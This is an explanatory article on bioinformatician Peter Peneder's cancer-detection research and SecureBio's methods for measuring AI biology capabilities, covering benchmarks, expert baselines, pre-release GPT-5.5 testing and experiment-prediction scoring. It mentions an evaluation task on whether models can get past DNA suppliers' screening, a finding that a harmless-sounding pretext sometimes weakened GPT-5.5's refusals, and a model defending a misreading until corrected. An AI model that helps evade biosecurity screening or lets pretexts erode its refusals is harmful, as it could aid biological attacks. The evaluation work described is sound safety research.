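# Peter Peneder and SecureBio's work on measuring AI biology capabilities

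## Who Peter Peneder is and what his job involves

Peter Peneder is a bioinformatician, someone who analyses biological data by computer, and he builds tests of what AI models can do in biology. He works at SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose AI group measures how far frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available, could help someone cause a biological catastrophe. He is also a mentor at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS's profile page, *Peter Peneder*, lists him as a senior research scientist on SecureBio's AI and Biotechnology Risks team. An undated company directory entry, The Org's *Peter Peneder*, lists him as a research scientist, presumably his title before a promotion, and places him in Austria.

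The directory is also the only source for his bachelor's in molecular biology and master's in bioinformatics, both with honours from the University of Vienna. He then did a doctorate in bioinformatics, also in Vienna. MATS confirms the doctorate, and The Org adds that he did it with the laboratory of Eleni Tomazou, who studies childhood cancers at St. Anna Children's Cancer Research Institute. Tomazou is the last author on both of the cancer papers described below, which is consistent with The Org's account.

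### Finding tumours in blood samples

Peter Peneder is the first of 36 authors on *Multimodal analysis of cell-free DNA whole-genome sequencing for pediatric cancers* (Peneder, Stütz et al., 2021), published in *Nature Communications*. Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the bloodstream, and in a person with cancer some of those pieces come from the tumour. Doctors who sequence this DNA (a "liquid biopsy") usually look for mutations, but many childhood tumours have few. Peneder and colleagues looked for a way around this problem.

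Their method relies on how cells pack DNA. Most DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and the wound stretches survive a cell's death better than the exposed ones. Different kinds of cell leave different stretches exposed, so the surviving fragments hold clues to the kind of cell they came from, even if that cell had no mutations. The team worked mainly on Ewing sarcoma, which makes up about 2% of cancers in children and adolescents. It was suitable because these tumours carry a well-known genetic fault, a fusion of two genes, which the team could use to check the new method.

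They sequenced 263 blood plasma samples: 200 from 95 patients with Ewing sarcoma, 41 from 31 patients with other sarcomas, and 22 from healthy adults. For each sample they measured the overall spread of DNA fragment lengths (tumour DNA tends to come in shorter pieces) and how fragment length varied along the genome. They also counted the fragments in each region, since a surplus or shortage can mean that the tumour has gained or lost part of a chromosome. In a new measurement, a program called LIQUORICE calculated how far the number of fragments dropped at sites where DNA is exposed specifically in Ewing tumours.

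The dip tracked the amount of tumour DNA closely when there was plenty of it. LIQUORICE flagged 58 of the 59 samples in which genetic methods put the tumour's share above 20%. It flagged 19 of the 39 samples with a smaller share, so on its own it missed about half of them. It also flagged 2 of the 90 samples in which genetic methods found no tumour DNA.

The team trained four standard kinds of machine-learning model, including a neural network, to make a diagnosis from each set of measurements, and repeated this 100 times. In each round they drew patients at random, with replacement, until they had made as many draws as there were patients. Samples from anyone drawn went into the training set, and everyone else's formed the test set. With n draws from n people, the chance of missing any one person is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%, so more than a third of the patients were in the test set in a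 typical round. Splitting by patient rather than by sample matters because many patients gave several samples, and a model trained on one of them could have learned to recognise the person instead of the disease. A final model, the meta-learner, took the predictions from the four sets of measurements and learned how much weight to give each.

On samples not used to train the models, the area under the curve reached 0.97. This is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient sample higher than a randomly chosen healthy one; guessing gets 0.5. At a threshold that cleared every healthy person in the test set, the meta-learner detected 85% of 103 samples from patients with clinical signs of a tumour, against 65% for the established genetic methods. Each comparison included a couple of dozen healthy people at most, so the same threshold might not clear everyone in a larger group. The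 LIQUORICE measurement alone distinguished Ewing sarcoma from other sarcomas with an area of 0.93. When the researchers discarded over 99% of the sequencing data to imitate a cheap clinical test, fragment length alone still scored 0.93 and beat the meta-learner.

Peneder and colleagues took particular care to check whether their result could be false. Their 22 healthy volunteers were too small a comparison group, so they added data on 46 more from two published studies. A classifier might then have learned which laboratory a sample came from, so they rescaled the three groups to the same average and spread, and tried to train classifiers to tell their own volunteers from those in the other studies. The classifiers did worse than chance, which the team traced to rescaling the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Rescaling had forced the groups to match overall, so any accidental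 difference in the training set had to appear reversed in the test set. They also shuffled the labels and confirmed that the models could then predict nothing.

The paper notes that no gold standard exists for measuring how much tumour DNA a blood sample holds, so the team checked its classifiers against medical imaging and three separate genetic measurements. It also acknowledges that the cohort was small, because the disease is rare, and that the analysis was retrospective, using stored samples. Routine clinical use would need a large study that follows new patients. Among 45 patients whose cancer had not spread, those with detectable tumour DNA relapsed and died sooner, which is some sign that the signal is clinically relevant.

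A year later, *LIQUORICE* (Peneder, Bock and Tomazou, 2022) released the program as free software that processes a sample in under 20 minutes on a laptop. Other cancer researchers have since used it. *Cell-free DNA methylome and fragmentome analysis for relapse monitoring of Ewing sarcoma* applied it to 982 stretches of DNA where the tumour's fused protein attaches.

Peneder doesn't explain in either profile what he carried over from cancer research into AI testing, so any link is an inference from the two kinds of work. The most direct link is the need to guard against leaks. An AI model that saw a test's questions during training can score well without being able to do the biology, much as a classifier can recognise a patient instead of a tumour, so test writers have to keep their questions out of training data or keep writing new ones. The meta-learner has a looser parallel in SecureBio's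 need to form a single view of an AI model from many tests. The cancer team could learn its weights from people whose diagnosis it knew, but nobody has a collection of AI models with known contributions to biological attacks, so SecureBio has to rely on human judgement to weigh the results. The habit of checking predictions against something outside the model, such as a scan, is probably the most relevant to his current work because, according to The Org, he is creating a benchmark of how well AI models predict the results of biological experiments.

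### SecureBio and its vocabulary

SecureBio's AI group grew out of requests from AI companies. Seth Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, a post he wrote on stepping down as the group's director, includes an account by his colleague Ben Mueller of how it started. The companies wanted help understanding what their models could do in biology "for good and for ill", and in February 2024 Mueller met Donoughe, then a postdoctoral biologist, and recruited him to lead the work. Concern about these capabilities predates the requests, and SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* page lists papers from 2023 on whether language models could widen access to dangerous biotechnology. The same page argues for measuring capabilities because a developer can introduce safeguards in time only if it knows when a model has crossed a capability threshold. SecureBio also works on the safeguards, including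 methods that remove hazardous knowledge from a model.

The group tripled its headcount in 2025, and Mueller says all the frontier AI companies now work with it. In a typical job in April 2026, SecureBio had about a week to test two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the filter on biological content switched off, and compared their scores with those of other models and human experts. The virologist Jasper Götting has since taken over from Donoughe.

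A classroom experiment can illustrate the terms that Peneder and his colleagues use. Suppose a student puts the gene for a green fluorescent protein into harmless laboratory bacteria, and the next morning none of the colonies glow. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as giving an AI model the student's notes and a photograph of the dish, asking what went wrong, and scoring the answer by a rule fixed in advance. A hundred such cases scored under one rule would make a benchmark, which allows comparison between models, and between models and people. The expert baseline is the score that trained molecular biologists get on the same cases. It means little unless the test conditions are reported, since an hour per case with a search engine will give a different baseline from five minutes without one.

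The manual will cover some of the hundred failures. Others require tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. For example, an experienced scientist might look at the dish and suspect that the cells had warmed up too soon on their way from the freezer. The technique is also dual-use, meaning that it is useful for legitimate research but could also help someone who wants to do harm. Manufacturers make insulin by moving a gene into a microbe, and the same general skill works with other genes, including harmful ones.

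Uplift is harder to measure than any of this. It is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with whatever else they would have used. Suppose 40 beginners try to make the glowing bacteria, 20 with an AI model and 20 with textbooks and the internet. If 14 succeed with the model and 9 without it, the uplift is 25 percentage points. A benchmark score can't provide that number, because a model might diagnose all hundred failed dishes and still add nothing if the beginners could have found the answers online or lacked the manual skill to carry out the advice. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe the group's recent work as moving in this direction, from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities.

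### What bears his name

Peneder's own contribution is hard to determine from public sources. According to both profiles, he builds evaluations of frontier models, and The Org also lists safeguards as part of his work. Both first-author papers described above are about cancer.

Peneder is not an author on SecureBio's best-known AI papers. He is not among the nine people listed on the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), a set of hard questions about practical virology, or in the much longer author list of the WMDP benchmark (2024), which tests for knowledge that could help in making weapons. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI models can carry out laboratory-related tasks with software tools, does not list him among its six authors either, but its acknowledgements thank him and eight other SecureBio colleagues for "discussions and feedback on the manuscript".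 The acknowledgement connects him to the paper as a reader of a draft, but does not show that he designed any of the tasks. Mueller's account of the new leadership lists Götting and three senior leaders under him, but not Peneder.

The gaps may not mean much. Neither profile gives the date he joined, and if he came with the 2025 expansion, he is unlikely to have been an author of the earlier papers. Evaluation work also leaves less of a public record than academic research. Some of it involves assessing unreleased models, and SecureBio deliberately does not license at least one of its test suites openly, so a scientist there can spend a year on a test that outsiders never read. Still, SecureBio's published methods and findings on AI are the work of the colleagues named on them, and neither profile indicates whether Peneder shares their views on how dangerous the models are.

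## How SecureBio builds and runs its tests

SecureBio starts by choosing a capability that would matter to someone planning an attack. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a 2025 talk about the group's methods, Bryce Cai says each evaluation should test one capability. The group can then combine several evaluations to cover one route to an attack, and recombine them if a different route becomes more worrying.

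SecureBio designed its best-known benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), to test troubleshooting, which means working out why a virology experiment failed and what to do next. Tutorials and chatbots can teach a newcomer the basics, but SecureBio reasons that people get stuck later, when an experiment goes wrong and they have no experienced colleague to ask. The test covers laboratory methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods. It excludes general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

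### Writing and marking the questions

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the team recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research (nearly six on average), partly by talking to dozens of them at a conference. These 68 experts submitted over 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, without either side knowing the other's identity. The team then dropped any question that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322, including 221 with an image. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary that appeared with the test, gives the number of experts as 57, perhaps because some had no questions in the final set.

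In the usual format, each question lists several statements, and a model must select all the correct ones and no others. A question about the student whose bacteria failed to glow might list five possible explanations, two of them right. A model gets no marks if it picks only one of the two, or if it picks both and adds a third. Reflection, an AI company that ran several SecureBio tests on its own model, describes this rule in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) for the second version of VCT, where questions have between four and ten statements.

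All-or-nothing marking makes guessing almost useless. With five statements, each of which can be part of the answer or not, there are 2^5 = 32 possible answers, so a blind guess is right about 3% of the time. With four statements the chance is 1 in 16, or about 6%, and with ten it is 1 in 1,024. On an ordinary multiple-choice question with five options and one right answer, a blind guess is right 20% of the time.

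The rule also penalizes partial knowledge heavily. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets an entire five-statement question right 0.8^5, or 33%, of the time. With ten statements, that falls to 11%.

### The expert baseline and the scores so far

To get an expert baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to their declared specialties. According to AI Frontiers, nobody answered a question they had helped to write or review, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that the virologists had internet access. The experts averaged 22.1%. That score doesn't measure how well virologists do their work, because the team deliberately kept questions that are hard to look up and marked them all-or-nothing. The answer key is also the consensus of a few specialists, and SecureBio concluded that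 individual experts are worse than it had expected at identifying that consensus.

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test in 2025. For a fairer comparison, SecureBio also compared o3 with each expert on just the questions that expert had answered, and o3 beat 94% of them. The first model to pass the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, over a year before SecureBio published the test. In April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, the highest score SecureBio had recorded, and outperformed every expert.

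If every question had five statements, the experts' score of 22.1% would correspond to judging about 74% of the statements correctly, and GPT-5.5's 52.0% to about 88%. GPT-5.5 did better than the experts, but the marking rule widens the gap between their scores.

SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 through the test at least ten times and reports a score of 52.0% ± 0.3%. The margin presumably describes how much the average would move if the team repeated the runs. It is too small to include the effect of which questions were chosen. If virologists had written a different 322 questions of the same kind, the score could easily have been two or three points higher or lower. The standard error from that source is at most √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322), or 2.8 points. This error can't account for a 30-point advantage over the experts, but it might account for a one-point difference between two models, although some of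 it cancels out when both models answer the same questions.

A second version, VCT-V2, came out in July 2026 with 279 questions. The number of questions with images fell from 221 to 172, while the number of text-only questions rose from 101 to 107, so SecureBio must have added or rewritten some questions as well as cutting others. Reflection tried the text-only questions on 13 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, and Reflection's own model, Beam, tied for third with 52%, about five questions behind. Experts scored 21.1%. The match with GPT-5.5's score is a coincidence, because that model took the older test, including the questions with images.

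### Testing models on tasks

An agentic evaluation gives a model software tools and a task that takes many steps. ABC-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, sets three such tasks, each of which could be a step toward obtaining dangerous DNA. In one, the model designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join into a longer sequence. In another, it writes code for a robot that joins the pieces by mixing small amounts of liquid. The third tests whether a model can get past the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. Answers earn partial credit for each criterion they meet.

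The expert baseline took 175 hours of work. Liu and colleagues hired biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of Python programming. They paid $200 per task and allowed up to five hours for each. The biologists could not use AI, and the team checked this by using screenshots and comparing submissions with AI-generated answers. The team ran each of eight models ten times on every task and left refusals out of the scores.

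| Task | Experts' mean score | Models' mean scores | Models that refused at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA fragment design | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 3 of 8 |
| DNA screening | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 of 8 |
| Liquid-handling robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | None |

Models did best on the two tasks that already have good instructions. The robot's manufacturer documents its programming language, and the method for joining DNA is standard. The screening task has no published protocol, and Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores there to the models' weakness at applying bioinformatics to a new problem. The screening results are based on less data than the others because three models refused the task every time and a fourth refused over 90% of the time. The paper claims that all tested models beat the median expert on all three tasks, but for screening that claim is based on four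 models.

The human scores are probably too low as well. Biologists normally design DNA fragments in a dedicated program, but here they had to write code, and several made programming mistakes. SecureBio acknowledges in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that the experts fell furthest behind the models in coding. It suggests that the screening task may be a better guide to biosecurity, since biological creativity matters more there and the experts came closest to the models.

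Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model that succeeded on a computer could succeed in a laboratory. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions for a commercial DNA-joining kit, webcam photographs of the robot's deck, and the locations of the ingredients. The model wrote the robot's code, and a human assistant tried to run it and pasted back any error messages, but changed nothing. Most errors were small, such as the wrong name for a type of plate, and the model fixed each after seeing the message once. The team ran the experiment three times, and sequencing confirmed that it produced the right DNA each time.

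Three successes are encouraging but too few to establish a reliable success rate, because a procedure that worked only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about one time in twenty. The experiment used a standard kit and harmless DNA, and a person loaded the scripts. It shows that a model's code can work on a real robot, which the simulated scores alone could not show.

ABLE, another agentic evaluation, tests whether a general-purpose model can operate biological AI models, which are specialised programs trained on data such as protein sequences. Its nine tasks cover a dual-use protein design project, from planning to choosing the best candidates. Mueller and Donoughe found that agents use the design tools effectively but apply their knowledge inconsistently over a long workflow. SecureBio has expert baselines for only three of the nine tasks.

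World Class Biology uses written questions to test knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. A model writes free-form answers to 96 questions, and markers check each answer against a list of points it must contain and errors it must avoid. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. Reflection reports that biologists with doctorates averaged under 14%.

SecureBio keeps the World Class Biology questions private, along with two tests modelled on VCT, one on molecular biology and one on human pathogens. Liu and colleagues withheld the wording of ABC-Bench's screening task to avoid drawing attention to hazardous ideas. SecureBio probably also wants to keep the World Class Biology questions out of training data, since it would struggle to replace 96 such rare questions.

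### A week with an unreleased model

SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and had to run most of these tests in that week. The team gave the later version four question-based tests at its highest reasoning setting, and ran ABC-Bench and ABLE. It also used BioTIER, 542 prompts that check whether a model refuses dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones. Three of the group's biologists then spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the two versions. One found that the later version, given a set of samples and a research aim, proposed much the same experiments as an unpublished study. That version also misread a published paper and defended its reading until the biologist pointed out the mistake.

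The biological filter was off because SecureBio can't measure ability from a blocked answer, but the model was still trained to refuse some requests. It refused 23% of the screening attempts in whole or in part, and refused so often on ABLE that SecureBio could conclude little from the few remaining runs. In the ABLE planning task, it began every run by refusing but still earned marks, because it then researched an "alternative" that met many of the original criteria.

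SecureBio declined to say whether GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 would refuse dangerous requests more reliably once released, because only GPT-5.4's refusal figures included the effect of its filter. SecureBio also had not systematically tried to jailbreak GPT-5.5, and said it was unsure whether the safeguards would stop a determined user.

### When a score misleads

Refusals can make a score understate a model's ability. So can weak elicitation, where testers fail to get the model's best work. For example, when Reflection ran SecureBio's multiple-response tests, some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and the marking program treated their answers as missing until Reflection corrected for it. SecureBio tries to get each model's best work by giving it suitable tools and the highest reasoning setting. Even so, o4-mini-high did better on the real robot than on the simulated one,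 apparently because it didn't always check its work unless someone showed it the errors.

An average score can also understate what a user could get by trying repeatedly. On ABC-Bench's fragment design task, Beam passed 23 of the 28 attempts it completed, or 82%, but it solved all ten problems at least once within three tries.

Leaving refusals out of a score creates the opposite risk, that the score overstates the model's ability. Suppose a model answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets 7 right. Its corrected score is 70%, but those 10 may have been the easiest. Scored this way, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 beat GPT-5.5 on the human pathogens test, though it refused over 90% of the questions. SecureBio marks such results on its charts, and for ABC-Bench it also publishes scores that count refusals as zero.

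Saturation is harder to fix, because once all models score near the top, a test can't tell them apart. Cai described many biology evaluations as "pretty much saturated" by December 2025, and models have since achieved perfect scores on two of the three ABC-Bench tasks. SecureBio watches for saturation on a public dashboard, which shows scores on more than a dozen measures for models from nine companies and combines them into a "Bio Capabilities Index". Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* records an $18,550 grant towards the project. SecureBio runs every model through the same pipeline, so its scores are easier to compare than the companies' own figures.

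The usable ceiling on VCT may be well below 100%, so the test may be closer to saturation at 52% than it looks. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which AI models' answers consistently differed from the experts' answer key. If the key is wrong, a model loses the mark for a correct answer. In Reflection's results for the human pathogens test, the top five models all scored between 60% and 61%. The remaining questions may be very hard, but errors in the key would produce the same pattern. It becomes difficult to tell which is the case once models are more accurate than the people who wrote the key.

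Most experts answer only part of a test, so the human baselines are also incomplete. Comparing each expert with the model on the same questions is fairer, but the result can be very noisy when the expert answered only a few. On World Class Biology, GPT-5.5 beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

### Who pays, and who can check

SecureBio earns money from the companies whose models it assesses. Mueller and Donoughe report that it licenses its evaluations to several frontier AI companies and has carried out major projects for them, including pre-release assessments. They also list a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and several grants from the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies founded. SecureBio might soften a finding to keep a client, or overstate a risk because funders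 who worry about biological risk have more reason to support the work if the risk looks serious.

Neither the annual review nor the GPT-5.5 report describes a safeguard against conflicts of interest, and the GPT-5.5 report doesn't say whether OpenAI paid for the assessment. SecureBio did publish findings that OpenAI might have preferred to keep quiet, including that a harmless-sounding reason could sometimes weaken the model's refusals. That is some evidence of independence, though outsiders can't know whether a client asked SecureBio to leave anything out.

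Government work reduces SecureBio's dependence on companies. It has a research contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SecureBio (2026) announced that it had also joined a consortium, led by the research organisation FAR.AI, that will monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI for the European Commission. Over three years, SecureBio will supply existing tests such as VCT, develop new ones, measure expert baselines and build the infrastructure for running evaluations.

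Keeping the questions private makes all of this harder to verify. Reflection's report shows that a company can run the tests itself, but a company has a stake in its own model's results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a reporting standard that two SecureBio scientists, Samira Nedungadi and Seth Donoughe, helped write, offers a partial remedy. It lets a developer leave hazardous details out of a public report if an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, sees them and confirms this in the report.

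The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, which also work as a checklist for anyone reading a biology score:

| Topic | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Threat | Which capability and what kind of attacker does the test concern? What score would be strong evidence either way? |
| Questions and marking | How many questions are there, and who checked the answers? |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model did the testers use, with which tools and safeguards? |
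| Model's score | How many runs were there, and how large is the uncertainty? |
| Human baseline | Who were the experts, and how did their test differ from the model's? |
| Interpretation | What result would have changed the conclusion? Did anyone disagree with it? |

McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a poor test can pass if the developer describes it fully. They wrote it for the reports that developers publish with their models, but its questions also suit an evaluator's report. SecureBio's account of GPT-5.5 is informative about elicitation and the model's scores but weaker on interpretation. SecureBio concludes that the model's potential to help experts plan "remains a critical biosecurity consideration", but doesn't name a score that would have changed this conclusion.

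## Testing models that outperform the experts

SecureBio's question-based tests compare a model's responses with answers from specialists, so they become unreliable once the model is more accurate than the specialists. Donoughe put this first among the problems he left to his successors in 2026.

His colleagues had anticipated the problem. In December 2025, Cai said that evaluations beyond human expert performance would need "a new set of tools", and in February 2026 Mueller and Donoughe called "super-expert capability uplift" the most challenging item on the group's agenda for the year. Researchers elsewhere are also struggling with it. The MATS profile of David Peinador Veiga, a mentor from outside SecureBio, includes a plan to evaluate scientific abilities beyond known science, "where ground truth is unavailable by definition".

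### Letting the experiment decide

Donoughe proposes tasks that people can't do but can still check. A mathematician who could never have found a proof may still be able to verify it. Similarly, biologists can ask a model to predict the result of an original experiment, then run the experiment to check. Even a question that every expert gets wrong is usable, because the answer comes from the experiment. Living systems are complex enough to provide an endless supply of such questions. Donoughe reports that SecureBio is putting a good deal of effort into this approach and finds it promising so far.

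Lennart Justen made a similar case in 2025, after tracking 27 models on eight biology benchmarks. Several of the benchmarks were close to saturation, and he thought that those built on expert consensus were of little further use. One alternative he discussed was "predictive biology", in which AI models predict the results of unpublished experiments. His precedent was CASP, the protein structure competition in which Google DeepMind's AlphaFold excelled. Laboratories give the organisers protein sequences, and entrants submit predicted structures before the laboratories release the actual ones.

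Peneder's own benchmark, which The Org mentions, appears to be of this kind. It is probably part of the effort that Donoughe describes, although he doesn't mention Peneder. Neither The Org nor MATS gives the benchmark's name, size or design, and SecureBio had released no results from it by July 2026.

### How to build a prediction test

SecureBio's method isn't public, but a classroom experiment can illustrate the choices involved. Suppose a class grows the glowing bacteria from the earlier example on two plates, one at 30 °C and one at 37 °C, and a model has to predict whether the cooler plate will glow more brightly.

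The organisers first have to define "more brightly". It could mean the light from the whole plate or the light per cell, after one day or after two. If they decide after seeing the plates, they can make almost any forecast look right, so they should write down beforehand the measurement, the threshold and what to do if nothing grows. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules of this sort for EDB-Bio, a prediction benchmark from Edison Scientific. For example, a drug counts as raising a gene's activity only if the activity rises by more than about 41% and the change passes a fixed statistical test.

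They also have to make sure the model hasn't been exposed to the answer. Unpublished results offer the best protection, but somebody has to share them or run the experiments. SecureBio may be able to run its own, since Mueller mentions "wetlab and superhuman science projects" involving Jon Sanders, its head of foundational research, though he doesn't connect them to Peneder's benchmark. It is easier to use papers published after a model's training data ends, but that only works until developers train the next model. Igoe and colleagues used published datasets and removed the result in question from the evidence they gave each model. This keeps the answer out of the prompt, but it might still have been in the training data.

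The experiment's result also has to be hard to predict without being random. A correct forecast isn't evidence of unusual skill if every biologist knows that the cooler plate will be brighter. But no forecaster can do well if the result changes each time the class repeats the experiment. Repeating some of the experiments would show how much of the difficulty is due to noise.

### Scoring a probability

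A model that gives an event an 80% chance should score better than one that gives it 60% if the event happens, and worse if it doesn't. The Brier score does this by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| Forecast that the cooler plate will be brighter | Score if it is | Score if it isn't |
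|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 0.6 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The bolder forecast scores 0.12 better when the event happens and 0.28 worse when it doesn't, so it does better on average only if such events happen more than 70% of the time. If an event has a true probability q and the forecast is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero when the forecaster gives the true probability, so exaggeration and excessive caution both make the score worse. The second term comes from the unpredictability of the experiment, and skill can't reduce it. If the result is a coin toss, that term is 0.25, so even a forecaster who gives the true probability scores 0.25.

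Answering 0.5 to every question, the simplest baseline, also scores 0.25. A better baseline is to answer with the base rate. If only 10% of genes respond to a drug, answering 0.1 for every gene will average 0.09, even though it uses no information about individual genes. A tougher baseline would average the results of similar past experiments, and a language model that can't beat it is adding little, however well it explains its forecasts.

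Experts should answer the same questions as the model, with the same information, but they may not be hard to outperform. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts by virologists, among others, of the results of a laboratory trial with beginners. The median virologist expected 30% of those working with only the internet to complete all three core tasks, but 6.6% did. One trial is too little evidence to judge virologists as forecasters. It would also be useful to test experts who can consult a model. Donoughe argues that scientists and AI systems increasingly produce knowledge together and that testing the model alone can mislead.

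It takes many questions to tell which of two good forecasters is better. If events happen 80% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0.8 will have an average Brier score only 0.01 better than one who always says 0.7. It would take about 250 independent questions for that gap to be twice its standard error.

### How well models predict experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 405 questions from studies published after 31 March 2025. Half the questions are about biology, and the rest are split between physics and chemistry. Specialists separated each paper's set-up from its result, then wrote a question that a model could answer by choosing from a list, giving a number or writing a short prediction. The team turned off web search so that models couldn't look up the papers. Writing and checking the questions required no new experiments, but it cost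 $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert time, or about $830 and 18 hours per question.

The models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and human experts working in their own subfields got about 20%. On Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 25.3% and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, came last with 14.7%. Much of that last score may be luck, because multiple-choice questions make up 40% of the test and have three or four options. If each has one right answer, random guessing on those questions alone would earn 10% to 13% overall.

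The experts were much better than the models at knowing when they could predict a result. Sehwag and colleagues asked both the experts and the models to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% when they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. The experts' overall accuracy was only about 20%, so they can't have used the top rating often. If they got at least 5% right at every other rating, they used the top rating for at most about a fifth of their answers.

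Models also did better on questions the experts rated as more predictable. A laboratory might therefore benefit more from a model if a biologist decided which of its predictions to trust. Background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average, while facts the models generated themselves usually lowered it.

These results are already dated, because the newest models in the study came out in December 2025. The questions are dated too, because they are public and the training data of a 2026 model could include both the benchmark and the papers behind it. Gemini 3 Pro marked the written answers and also topped the leaderboard, which looks suspicious, but Sehwag and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy when they repeated the marking with GPT-5.2.

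Newer evidence comes from EDB-Bio, where each question gives a model a hypothesis and up to 16 results from related experiments. A hypothesis might be that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model then estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. Exactly half of the hypotheses are true, and always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. Igoe and colleagues found that neither Claude Opus 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly better than that.

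Yet both models could tell likely hypotheses from unlikely ones. Their areas under the curve, the measure Peneder used for his cancer classifiers, were 0.75 and 0.74. A model can rank hypotheses well and still get a poor Brier score if its probabilities are too low. For example, a model that gives every true hypothesis a probability of 0.3 and every false one 0.1 ranks them perfectly, but if half the hypotheses are true, its average score is (0.49 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.25, the same as if it had answered 0.5 every time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also gave probabilities that were too low overall, though their error was less extreme.

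Some of that caution may have been reasonable. Igoe and colleagues balanced true and false hypotheses for the test, but the original datasets aren't evenly split. A model that starts from a low probability, on the assumption that most drugs don't affect most genes, might do well in a real laboratory. Telling the models to start from 0.5 made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but their rankings worse. Igoe and colleagues had much better results by training several versions of a smaller open-weight model to give accurate probabilities. The best version reached a Brier score of 0.177 and an area of 0.82.

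Opus 5's forecasts contained useful information that its stated probabilities obscured. Someone with enough past results could recover much of it by rescaling the forecasts, but a safety evaluator who looked only at the Brier score might conclude that the model had no ability to predict these experiments. A benchmark for biosecurity should probably report both ranking and calibration (how well the stated probabilities match what happens).

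A model's skill in one field may also be a poor guide to its skill in another. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two kinds of biological data and tested it on a third, it still gave probabilities on the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses. SecureBio would presumably prefer to test predictions on harmless experiments, but if frontier models have the same limitation, the results might not carry over to the hazardous work it is worried about.

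### What prediction can't test

Donoughe acknowledges that prediction is a poor test of new ideas, insights, judgement, research directions and theories, because their value usually takes a long time to emerge and is hard to trace to any one result. He adds that "the most consequential science" happens in these areas.

*evaluating llm hypothesis generation in biology is hard*, an essay signed "austin", illustrates the point with the history of mRNA vaccines. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman guessed that swapping one building block of RNA for a modified version would stop the body from attacking the RNA. They were right, but *Nature* rejected the work as unimportant, and its value only became obvious nearly two decades later, with the Covid-19 vaccines. Reviewers scoring the idea for importance would probably have given it a low score. Scoring ideas by whether they are true doesn't solve the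 problem either, because a wrong hypothesis can still lead to a useful experiment.

The essay suggests giving an AI model a harmless goal, such as stabilising a protein, and letting it run experiments through an automated laboratory. The score would depend on whether the model succeeded and how many rounds it needed. This would test judgement as well as prediction, since the model would have to choose what to try next. The test would be slow and expensive, and would only work for goals a laboratory can reach in a reasonable time. The essay concedes that even this test would not be enough.

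A smaller version of the same idea is to have a model choose experiments from a list. When Igoe and colleagues tried this, one of their trained models got about 2.5 times as much information from each experiment as the best frontier model. So better probabilities can lead to better choices about what to test, but the model didn't have to come up with the experiments itself.

Evaluators can also compare a model's proposals with what scientists actually did. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, the model proposed experiments much like those in an unpublished study. Such a match shows that a model can plan like a good biologist, but not that it plans better than one, because an idea better than the scientists' would look like a wrong answer.

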